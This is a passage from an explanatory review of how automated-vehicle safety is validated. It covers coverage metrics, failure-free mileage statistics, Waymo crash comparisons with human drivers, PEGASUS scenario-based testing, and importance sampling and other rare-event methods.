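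For a continuous factor, the coverage score for the same runs also depends on how the tester divides the range into intervals. Suppose four runs use cyclists at 5.5, 6.5, 12.2 and 12.8 km/h, from a range of 5 to 15 km/h. With two equal intervals, both contain a run, and coverage is 100%. With five intervals of 2 km/h, the runs fall into only two of them, and coverage is 40%. With ten intervals of 1 km/h, it is 30%. If the tester keeps two intervals but moves the boundary from 10 km/h to 13 km/h, all four runs fall into the lower interval, and coverage drops from 100% to 50%.

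One response is to use the data, rather than fixed intervals, to divide up the range of scenarios. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method called GUARD, which does this with a statistical model. The tester then depends on that model being right in regions with few tests.

How the tester divides a scenario into factors can change the guarantee even more. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about models that answer questions about pictures, which are tested by altering both the picture and the wording of the question. Suppose the picture and the question each have five kinds of alteration, and each kind has five strengths. One tester treats "picture alteration" and "question alteration" as two factors with 25 values each, so covering every pair takes 625 tests. Another treats kind and strength as separate factors, which gives four factors with five values each, and 25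 tests can cover every pair. Both testers can report 100% pairwise coverage, but the second has run only 4% of the first one's combinations.

### Coverage measures for driving

Researchers on automated driving have proposed several other things to count. Franco-Vivo's *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2025) distinguishes coverage of scenarios, situations and requirements. Mühlenstädt and Bause add a measure that represents traffic as a graph, with road users as points and their relative positions as links.

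| Measure | What the tester counts | How a high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Types of scenario that occur in the tests | The list omits a type, or each type occurs only in a mild form |
| Situation coverage | Different starting arrangements and conditions | Most arrangements never bring the road users into conflict |
| Requirement coverage | Requirements that at least one test checks | Each requirement gets one easy test |
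| Graph-based coverage | Patterns of position among road users | A pattern occurs, but not at the speeds common on real roads |

Yildiz and colleagues base scenario coverage on a list of 95 types of conflict from a large study of American drivers, such as a rear-end approach or a turn across another car's path. People label some video clips by type, and a vision-language model trained on those clips labels many more. A smaller model then learns to produce the same labels from the vehicle's own sensor data with less computation, which makes it practical to score a large collection of drives. But the list describes the conflicts of human drivers, and the smaller model can repeat the larger one's labelling mistakes.

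Franco-Vivo's experiment shows that a set of tests can score high on situation coverage even when few of them are useful. Simulated pedestrians stood beside a 99-metre stretch of road as a car approached. A test counted as useful if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. With one pedestrian, random movement produced high coverage, but only 3.8% of the tests were useful. A pedestrian trained by trial and error to create such encounters scored lower on coverage, but 16% of its tests were useful. Part of the coverage gap arose because each test stopped as soon as it became useful, leaving less time for new situations. With five pedestrians, the trained ones had higher coverage too.

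In the graph-based method, a program searches each traffic scene for 18 patterns, such as a "cut-out", in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane. Mühlenstädt and Bause compared 17,000 real scenes from American cities with 2,050 scenes from the Carla simulator. Cut-outs at intersections occurred in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in simulation, at 42.3% against 31.8%. A developer can use such a comparison to decide which scenes to add, but the 18 patterns covered only 62% of the road users. Instead of a list, a second version of the method uses a neural network that places similar scenes close together. The tester then looks for real scenes with no simulated scene within a distance that someone has to choose.

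Some tools merge several measures into one number. *WM-Cov* (2026) gives a formula for driving simulation that takes a weighted average of the coverage of single categories (weight α) and the coverage of pairs (weight 1 − α). A set of tests that covers 90% of the categories and 40% of the pairs scores 80% when α is 0.8 and 50% when α is 0.2.

Carmakers have not settled on a measure or a target either. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), 21 practitioners at a large automotive company rated how to argue that testing of an end-to-end driving system is complete as one of their two most pressing problems. A literature search found 17 relevant papers on end-to-end systems, of which 16 were about generating dangerous scenarios and only one was about completeness. Practitioners considered that paper highly relevant, but Song and colleagues say it is still unclear what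 the coverage target should be, what level is achievable, how to measure coverage and how it relates to safety.

### Why full coverage gives no risk figure

The link to safety is missing for a mathematical reason. Suppose the conditions of driving fall into groups, where p_i is the share of driving in group i and f_i is the system's failure rate there. The overall failure rate is

p_1 f_1 + p_2 f_2 + … + p_n f_n

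Coverage doesn't measure how often each group of scenarios occurs or how often the system fails in it. A group counts once whether it occurs every day or once a decade, and a single pass is weak evidence about the failure rate within it. If a tester runs one test in each of 100 groups and all of them pass, coverage is 100%. A system that fails one run in a hundred in every group would still pass all 100 tests 37% of the time.

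In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), the software researchers Dick Hamlet and Ross Taylor compared partition testing with random testing, which ignores the groups. Partition testing was better at finding faults only when the tester had drawn groups narrowly around expected faults, so that a test in one of those groups had a good chance of failing. They also found that a run of passes in partition testing, as usually practised, gave little reason for confidence in the software.

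If 100 tests drawn at random from real use all pass, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in that use is below about 3%. Passing 100 tests from a covering array does not support the same conclusion, because the array may test blinding sun as often as good light, even if blinding sun is much rarer in real use.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Every score so far depends on a list of factors or scenario types. Testers can use statistics to estimate how much is missing from that list. In 2019 Florian Hauer and colleagues compared this task to the coupon collector's problem in probability, which is to work out how many random coupons a collector must draw, one at a time, to complete a set. Each type of scenario is a coupon, and each recorded encounter is a draw.

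If there are N types and all are equally common, the expected number of draws is

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For the 95 conflict types above, this comes to about 488 encounters if all types are equally common. Real types vary widely in frequency, and the rarest ones determine how long the collection takes. If one type makes up one encounter in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester also has to assume how rare the rarest relevant type is, and cannot estimate this from recorded drives if that type has never appeared in them.

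Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how often new types will appear without knowing how many types exist. The tester divides the number of types that have occurred exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 40 types have occurred once in 10,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is about 0.4%. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous a new type would be, and it could be anything from an odd-looking trailer to a child on the motorway.

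Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the list of driving conditions in the last section, has argued that rare surprises may be so numerous that finding and fixing them one by one hardly improves safety. In an invented example, vehicle A has ten kinds of surprise left, each occurring once every 100,000 km, while vehicle B has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every billion km. Both vehicles encounter a surprise about every 10,000 km, so their safety records look alike. Each company then drives a million kilometres, encounters about 100 surprises and fixes every kind it has found. Company A will almost certainly have found all ten kinds, so its surprises stop. Company B will have found only about 100 of its 100,000 kinds, so its rate of surprises falls by just 0.1%.

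However, each kind of surprise would appear about ten times in company A's log, while almost every entry in company B's would be the only one of its kind. By Turing and Good's estimate, B's next surprise is almost certain to be of a new kind.

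## How much driving would show that a vehicle is safe

A tester can measure how often rare, unexpected scenarios cause harm without listing them in advance. If a vehicle drives in ordinary traffic, scenarios arise about as often as they will in service, including ones nobody thought of, and the tester only has to count the failures. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a form of random testing, in which every stretch of driving is a draw from the operational distribution. The draws are representative only if the test driving resembles driving in service. For example, testing a fleet only on dry weekday mornings measures its risk only in those conditions.

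### The failure-free distance

Suppose a vehicle fails at a rate of r per mile, where a failure might be a death, an injury or a crash. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the tester needs a distance that a vehicle with rate r would complete without failure only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

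n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

The 3% bound for 100 passed tests in the last section comes from the same formula.

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

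The required distance depends on how much confidence the tester wants. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% for vehicle components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to 422 million. These figures assume that nobody dies during the test. If one person dies, the vehicles must drive 435 million miles in total to support the same claim at 95% confidence. Two deaths would raise the total to 578 million.

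### RAND's three questions

A clean record only shows that the failure rate is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles vehicles would have to drive to measure their failure rate precisely, and how many to show that they are better than human drivers. The table gives their answers.

| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
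|---|---|---|---|
| How far without a failure, to show a rate no higher than this? | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| How far to measure such a rate to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| How far to show a rate 20% lower than this? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 8.8 billion miles follows from the number of deaths the tester has to observe. The uncertainty in a count of x events is roughly the square root of x, so a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 20% requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, observing that many deaths takes 8.8 billion miles.

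Kalra and Paddock give two answers to the last question for deaths, 5 billion miles and 11 billion miles. Both assume a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, and both use 95% confidence. They differ in statistical power, which is the chance that the test will detect a real improvement. With 5 billion miles the power is 50%, so this safer fleet would fail the test half the time. Raising the power to 80% takes 11 billion miles.

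A bigger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. If the vehicles' death rate were 80% lower than the human rate, a test of 578 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would have about an 87% chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers. If the rate were only 5% lower, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test would take 215 billion miles.

They also treat the human rate as known and fixed, which makes the test look easier than it is. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

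The same formula applies to the European Commission's indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, or 10^−7 per hour. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 30 million hours without a death. RAND's 100 vehicles would take 34 years to drive that long, and at 25 miles per hour they would cover 750 million miles. The European test is longer than RAND's because its limit is lower than the American death rate, which at that speed is about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours.

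### The older limit from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concluded that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of life-critical software. Requirements for some safety-critical systems allowed a failure probability of no more than 10^−9 per hour. By the formula above, confirming that takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 340 years for a thousand identical computers running at once.

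Butler and Finelli considered two ways around the problem. One was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers repair faults. The researchers found that these models still required excessive testing. Zhao and colleagues add that the models can occasionally be seriously wrong even for a system they usually fit.

The other approach was to run several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Engineers could test each program to that level in about 300,000 hours. But Butler and Finelli doubted that the failures would be independent. To check, engineers would have to measure how often both programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. A carmaker faces the same problem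 when multiplying the failure rates of a camera system and a laser system, because heavy rain can weaken both.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the limit through Bayesian statistics, which describe how evidence should change a person's beliefs. Suppose an assessor begins with no view about the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After a time T without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

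T / (T + t)

For an assessor who relies on test results alone, a system that has run for a billion hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another billion. Likewise, 275 million miles without a death would give this assessor even odds that the next 275 million would also pass without one. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raised the reliability that an assessor could justify, though not far enough for the most demanding requirements.

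### What prior evidence can save

The requirement for driverless cars is less extreme, so other evidence could make a practical difference. Before a vehicle is driven on the road, there are usually results from simulation, track tests and earlier versions, which the failure-free formula does not account for. A Bayesian assessor can use these results to give each possible failure rate a starting probability, called a prior, and then update it as the miles accumulate.

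Choosing the prior is difficult because the assessor may be able to justify only one statement, such as "I am 90% sure that this vehicle's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate." Many priors fit that statement, and some are more optimistic than the evidence warrants. In conservative Bayesian inference, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, the assessor uses the driving record to update every prior that fits the statement, then adopts the least favourable result.

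For a record without deaths, the worst prior is easy to find. Write h for the human death rate. The assessor's statement puts 90% of the probability at or below h/10, and a clean record gives least support to a vehicle at the top of that range, so the worst prior puts the whole 90% there. It puts the other 10% just above h, where a vehicle is worse than a human driver but still has the best possible chance of a clean record. After n miles without a death, the odds that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver are

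9 × e^(0.9hn)

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes 76 million miles instead of 275 million.

In return, the assessor has to justify being 90% sure at the start. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 300 million miles, slightly more than with the original formula. One who starts 95% sure needs no driving, because the prior is already sufficient. Much of the evidence for safety therefore has to come from the simulations and track tests that support the prior.

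A single death can also leave the assessor with no confidence in the vehicle. The worst prior that fits the statement puts the 90% at a death rate of zero, which the death rules out. To prevent this, the assessor must also justify a minimum death rate, above zero, that no real vehicle could beat.

Testers can also drive less by counting an event that is more common than deaths. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. An emergency braking system sometimes brakes for no reason, and the example requires this to happen no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Such collisions are far more common than deaths, so the test is much shorter, but the tester then has to work out how unwanted braking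 relates to deaths. Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed the published methods for reducing road testing and found that all of them had substantial gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### What Waymo's record shows about injuries

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would have needed more than 12 years to drive that far. By early 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week.

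Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. Its own crash data come from reports that it must file with NHTSA. The human figures come from police records and estimates of distance driven. They cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because people do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police.

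| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, and those involving cyclists were 86% below it. The reduction was smallest in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. At junctions there were 15 injury crashes, against an expected 404.

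Waymo researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, both led by Kusano. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes of any kind. The second covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

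The choice of benchmark greatly affects the result. RAND's national injury figure, 77 per 100 million miles, is 0.77 per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 would be only 13% lower. But RAND's figure is for injured people on all kinds of road, including freeways and quiet rural ones, while Waymo's is for vehicles involved in injury crashes on city streets, so the local comparison is much fairer. The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the human benchmark would fall to about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage to about 74%.

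Research from outside the company also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 in four cities. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo. Waymo must report even trivial contact, whereas people rarely call the police about a scrape. For the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, researchers therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

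After the researchers' exclusions, 64 driverless Waymo crashes remained in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in figures that Smart Cities Dive reported. With 64 crashes, allowing only for chance, Waymo's true rate could be about 60% to 76% lower than the human rate. The researchers may also have misjudged which crashes to exclude, but even if they had wrongly excluded another 64, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower.

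The results varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two comparisons cover different years and count different crashes, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the busy areas where it operates. Both sets of percentages therefore depend on where and how the crashes were compared, as well as on the driving system.

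### Objections to the comparison

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The cars also often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger.

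Empty cars probably explain part of the fall in injuries. But Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that deployed an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty cars cannot explain most of the fall.

Other differences are harder to remove. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo has no figures for how far people drive at each hour, so it cannot adjust for this. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance claims offer a partial check on the effect of older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those for the overall driving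 population and 90% lower than those for recent cars with modern driver-assistance features.

All of this evidence is about one company, Waymo. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because it had no figures for how far they had driven.

### Why the record does not settle deaths

Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open, and that there were better ways to prevent fatal crashes in any case. The evidence on injuries is now strong enough to conclude that Waymo's vehicles are safer than human drivers on the city streets where the company operates. Zipper's claim that the question is open is more convincing for deaths.

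Waymo's 271.3 million miles can't be compared directly with RAND's 275 million, because RAND's formula requires a distance driven with no deaths and Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

By a rough calculation, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance at the national rate. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate. Anywhere from none to all three of those crashes could have been fatal. If none were, the record would barely support the claim that Waymo's death rate is below the national one, and if all three were, the rate would look no better than the human one. The right benchmark for city streets may also differ from the national rate, which includes freeways.

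The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same kinds of crashes cause both, but it does not show how large the fall in deaths is. A system could avoid nearly all the usual serious crashes and still have a rare fault that is fatal when it occurs. Waymo also cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results depend on how accurately the simulation matches real driving.

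### What an update does to past miles

The failure-free formula assumes that the chance of failure is the same for every mile. Zhao and colleagues point out that software updates and changes in the surroundings can alter that chance. Miles recorded before an update come from a version of the system that is no longer on the road.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware versions because splitting them up would weaken the statistics. It notes that recent miles affect the results more because there are more of them. More than a third of the total dates from the first half of 2026.

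The combined figure is a reasonable measure of Waymo's overall effect on safety, but a poor way to detect a bad software release. Suppose the company updates its software every two months, so each version drives about 35 million miles. If one version doubled the rate of injury crashes, it would add about 23 crashes to a total of roughly 180. The reduction in injury crashes over the whole record would fall only from 82% to 80%.

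For injuries, the company can solve this by evaluating each version separately. A version with Waymo's present injury rate would have about an 85% chance of showing, within 2 million miles, that it was better than the human benchmark. The fleet drives that far in half a week. Deaths are too rare for this approach to work. Even if a version covered all 35 million miles without a death, the company could conclude from the formula only that the version's death rate was below 8.6 per 100 million miles, which is nearly eight times the human rate.

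An assessor could give partial credit for miles driven before an update. If each old mile counted as half a mile, 200 million old miles and 35 million new ones would count as 135 million, but someone would have to justify that fraction. Engineers who can show that an update changed only the passenger display could argue for full credit, while old miles might deserve very little credit after the perception system is retrained. Conservative Bayesian inference requires a similar judgment, because the assessor has to state how confident they are that the update made nothing worse.

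### Moving to a new city

A new city can change the risk even if the software stays the same, because it changes how often each condition occurs. Suppose a system causes an injury once in ten million miles on clear roads and once in 100,000 miles on snow. Its overall injury rate will be about six times higher in a city where 5% of driving is on snow than in a city without snow, and no amount of driving in the snowless city would have shown this. Waymo's published record comes from cities with little or no snow.

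Human crash rates also vary between cities. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while its own rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. A company that promised a new city the average 82% reduction would be assuming that the two rates would differ there by the same proportion as they do on average elsewhere. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* addresses this problem for insurers, who must decide how much weight to give past claims when a fleet's operating conditions change.

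### Evidence that arrives after release

Waymo accumulated most of the miles that now support its case while carrying the public, so officials could not have had them when deciding whether to allow the service. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, told a committee of the US Congress that it might be impossible to know how safe autonomous vehicles were until they were widely used. She expected the answer to come quickly once many were on the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that 10,000 vehicles could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks.

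But everyone on the road would bear the risk during the test. Vehicles only as safe as human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 275 million miles. In the 11-billion-mile test, a fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would still be involved in about 99 deaths.

Companies can gather some evidence beforehand by testing with a trained driver ready to take over. But the results then measure the system and the driver together. When the driver intervenes, engineers have to estimate what the vehicle would have done alone.

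Kalra also discussed "shadow mode", in which a person drives while the automated system makes decisions that the car does not carry out. Engineers compare these decisions with the driver's. A carmaker with many cars on the road could log a huge distance this way in weeks or months. But this is an open-loop test, so it cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the system's decisions.

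Kalra therefore recommended releasing vehicles gradually and allowing wider use only as they met stricter safety criteria. For example, a fleet of 100 cars as safe as Waymo's, driving day and night, could cover 2 million miles in about five weeks. That would probably be enough to show that the cars had a lower injury rate than human drivers. A regulator could ask for that evidence before allowing a thousand cars, but would have to allow the first hundred without it.

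## Choosing the scenarios that matter

Before the first hundred cars carry passengers, their manufacturer can stage dangerous encounters instead of waiting for them. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose the kinds of encounter that could end in a crash and run them, mostly in simulation. The German project PEGASUS developed a detailed version of this method. It began in January 2016 with a budget of €34.5 million and 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen. The partners wanted to avoid test driving on an impossible scale. Steininger (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that a system would have to drive 6.14 billion kilometres to show, with 95% confidence, that it halved the rate of fatal motorway crashes.

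### From recordings to test cases

PEGASUS used the example of a "highway chauffeur", a system that drives by itself on motorways at up to 130 km/h. In one scenario, the automated car approaches a slow traffic jam on a bend in summer rain.

The first step is to find out which encounters happen. *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues) lists its project's sources: accident databases, test drives, studies that record ordinary drivers, simulators and expert knowledge. Accident data cover only a short time around the crash, while recordings of ordinary drivers contain many hours in which little happens, so a program searches the recordings. For every moment, it estimates how likely the car is to be in a given type of scenario, such as another car cutting in. It then saves the relevant snippets and groups them into logical scenarios.

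Next, engineers set a range for each variable. In the traffic jam scenario, the jam moves at 0 to 30 km/h. The car approaches at 80 to 130 km/h and starts 50 to 300 metres away. The bend has a radius of 600 to 900 metres, and rain falls at 0.1 to 10 millimetres an hour. The saved snippets show how often each value occurs in traffic. PEGASUS also has a standard way to describe scenarios, called the 6-Layer Model. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) credits the model with helping manufacturers, regulators and test organisations understand one another.

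The engineers use these ranges to choose concrete cases, such as a car travelling at 100 km/h, 200 metres behind a jam moving at 30 km/h. A recording contains distances measured from the car that made it. If the simulator replayed those distances unchanged, the test vehicle could never hit the jam, however late it braked. Pütz and colleagues therefore convert the distances into fixed paths for the other vehicles.

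Engineers simulate all the logical scenarios, using a program that varies their values to search for critical cases. They repeat selected cases on a test track with remotely guided dummies and robot-driven cars. Finally, they test on public roads, following guidelines on route, weather and time of day instead of working through the list of scenarios. If something surprising happens on the road, they add it to the database and replay it in simulation.

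Each step relies on an assumption that could be wrong. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, point out that recordings reveal a danger only if it left a trace in the data. The roads where the recordings were made must also resemble the roads where the system will drive. Engineers who choose values by how often they occur will get realistic tests but may leave out the unlikely combinations that cause crashes.

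### Judging a test run

After a run, engineers need to know how dangerous it was, even if nothing collided. The usual measure is time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed or direction. For a car behind a slower vehicle it is

time to collision = distance between them / (speed of the car − speed of the vehicle ahead)

In the concrete case above, the car is closing on the jam at 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, so it starts 10.3 seconds from a collision. At 130 km/h, 50 metres behind a stationary jam, it would start 1.4 seconds from one.

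Engineers also need a threshold for labelling runs as critical. Neurohr and colleagues report one method from earlier work, which is to have people mark recorded scenarios as critical or harmless and then fit the threshold to their judgements.

Time to collision is quick to compute but leaves out a lot. If one car follows another at a distance of 5 metres, both at exactly 100 km/h, the time to collision is infinite, but if the front car brakes hard, the rear car will almost certainly hit it. Neurohr and colleagues conclude that a single measure is unlikely to capture every kind of danger, so testers need several.

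A very low time to collision can also mean that the test is unfair. From 130 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 82 metres to stop. If it starts 50 metres behind a stationary jam, braking cannot prevent a crash. Li and colleagues call it a false rejection when a system fails a test that its vehicle could not physically pass. A test that is too easy can produce a false acceptance. For example, if a car reaches a green light without needing to change speed, a system that ignores traffic lights will also pass.

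The most informative tests are the hardest ones the vehicle can still pass. In the review by Song and colleagues at a large automotive company, practitioners highly valued a method that calculates these cases from braking distance and acceleration. They said differences between systems are clearest near this limit.

PEGASUS also considers who caused a crash. It evaluates whether the car kept a safe distance, avoided a collision, caused the situation, and limited the harm. In an example from Steininger, the car failed on the first two points but passed on the others, and it passed overall. That is reasonable when another driver swerves into the car, but a reader who sees only "pass" would not know there had been a collision.

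Engineers then have to combine the results of thousands of runs. The share of runs that passed is a poor measure of safety because, like coverage, it doesn't account for how often each scenario occurs. Zhao and colleagues propose the *probability of failure per scenario*, the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from real use. It is the weighted sum from the section on coverage, with logical scenarios as the groups.

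Weighting each type of scenario by how often it occurs also shows where more testing is needed. Suppose a system passes 100 tests in each of 100 types of scenario. For any one type, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. A failure rate near 3% could mean failures in about 0.6% of all encounters if that type makes up 20% of them, but in only about three in ten million if it makes up one in 100,000.

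### Oversampling danger and correcting for it

A tester who wants a failure rate for the whole system does not have to run scenarios as often as they occur. *Importance sampling* allows the tester to run dangerous cases far more often and then correct for having done so. Write p(x) for the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) for its probability in the test. After n tests, the estimated failure rate is

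(1/n) × [I(x_1) × p(x_1)/q(x_1) + … + I(x_n) × p(x_n)/q(x_n)]

where I(x) is 1 if the system failed in scenario x and 0 if it passed. If the tester makes a scenario 500 times as common as it is on the road, each failure in it counts as one five-hundredth of a failure.

In the example from the first section, one crossing in 1,000 happens in blinding sun, where the system fails once in a hundred. It fails once in a million in good light, so the overall rate is 11 failures per million crossings. Suppose the tester runs 20,000 crossings, half of them in blinding sun. The system should fail about 100 times in the sun, and each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.002 / 20,000, or 10 per million. Random testing would need about 9 million crossings to produce 100 failures.

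However, the 10,000 runs in good light will usually contain no failures, which makes the estimate slightly too low. In about one campaign in a hundred, they will contain a failure with a weight of nearly 2, and the estimate will jump to about 110 per million. The method is right on average, but the estimate from a single campaign can be badly wrong if the tester has undersampled conditions where failures occur. A tester who did not know that the system could fail in good light would have no reason to expect the jump.

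Researchers first accelerated tests of single manoeuvres. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) cites studies of lane changes and of following another car. Accelerating tests of a whole drive is harder because the weights that correct for the simulator's altered probabilities multiply from one moment to the next. If a simulator doubles the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre at each of 20 moments, a run in which all 20 happen has a weight of about one in a million. Other runs have very large weights, so the estimate varies widely from one test campaign to the next.

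Shuo Feng and colleagues addressed this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the simulated vehicles around the test car to choose dangerous manoeuvres, using a program that learns from trial and reward. Because nearly every moment of normal traffic is useless for learning how crashes happen, they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, so they called the method "dense". They tried it with a real automated car on a motorway track and an urban one, surrounded by simulated traffic. They estimated that it measured safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than natural driving would.

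A speed-up of 1,000 would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to 275,000, which a small fleet could drive on a track. But the correction only restores the frequencies in the researchers' model of traffic. If the model never includes a driver reversing down a slip road, weighting the results cannot account for that event. The car's cameras also cannot detect simulated vehicles on a real track, so the trial is much better evidence about the car's decisions than about its perception.

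Feng worked on related methods before and after the *Nature* paper. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (2022) uses earlier results to choose each new test and combines cheap, rough simulations with detailed ones. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the surrounding traffic to the vehicle under test, because traffic designed to expose one system's weaknesses may miss another's. A 2026 paper by Feng and colleagues in *Nature Communications* uses dense learning to improve a vehicle's safety as well as measure it. Because Feng co-wrote the 2024 and 2026 papers, they are not independent checks of the original speed-up.

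Testers can also estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. In *subset simulation*, the tester first finds the most dangerous 10% of ordinary runs, for instance those with the shortest time to collision. The tester then generates variations on those runs, keeps the most dangerous 10%, and repeats the process. If the sixth stage reaches crashes, their probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, this takes about 6,000 runs, while random testing would need a million on average to produce a single crash.

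The practitioners in Song and colleagues' review said their company already used similar techniques, but scenarios with many variables remained a serious limit. Subset simulation also depends on crashes being preceded by near misses, so it could overlook a perception fault that makes the car drive into a pale truck but never causes a milder version of the same mistake.

### Programs that hunt for failures

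If engineers only want to find faults to repair, they can drop the weights and let a program search for failures. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafePlanner* with Apollo, the open driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They read its planning code and extracted 80 possible changes between driving situations, such as from following a lane to turning right at a traffic light. They combined these with 32 kinds of behaviour by other vehicles.

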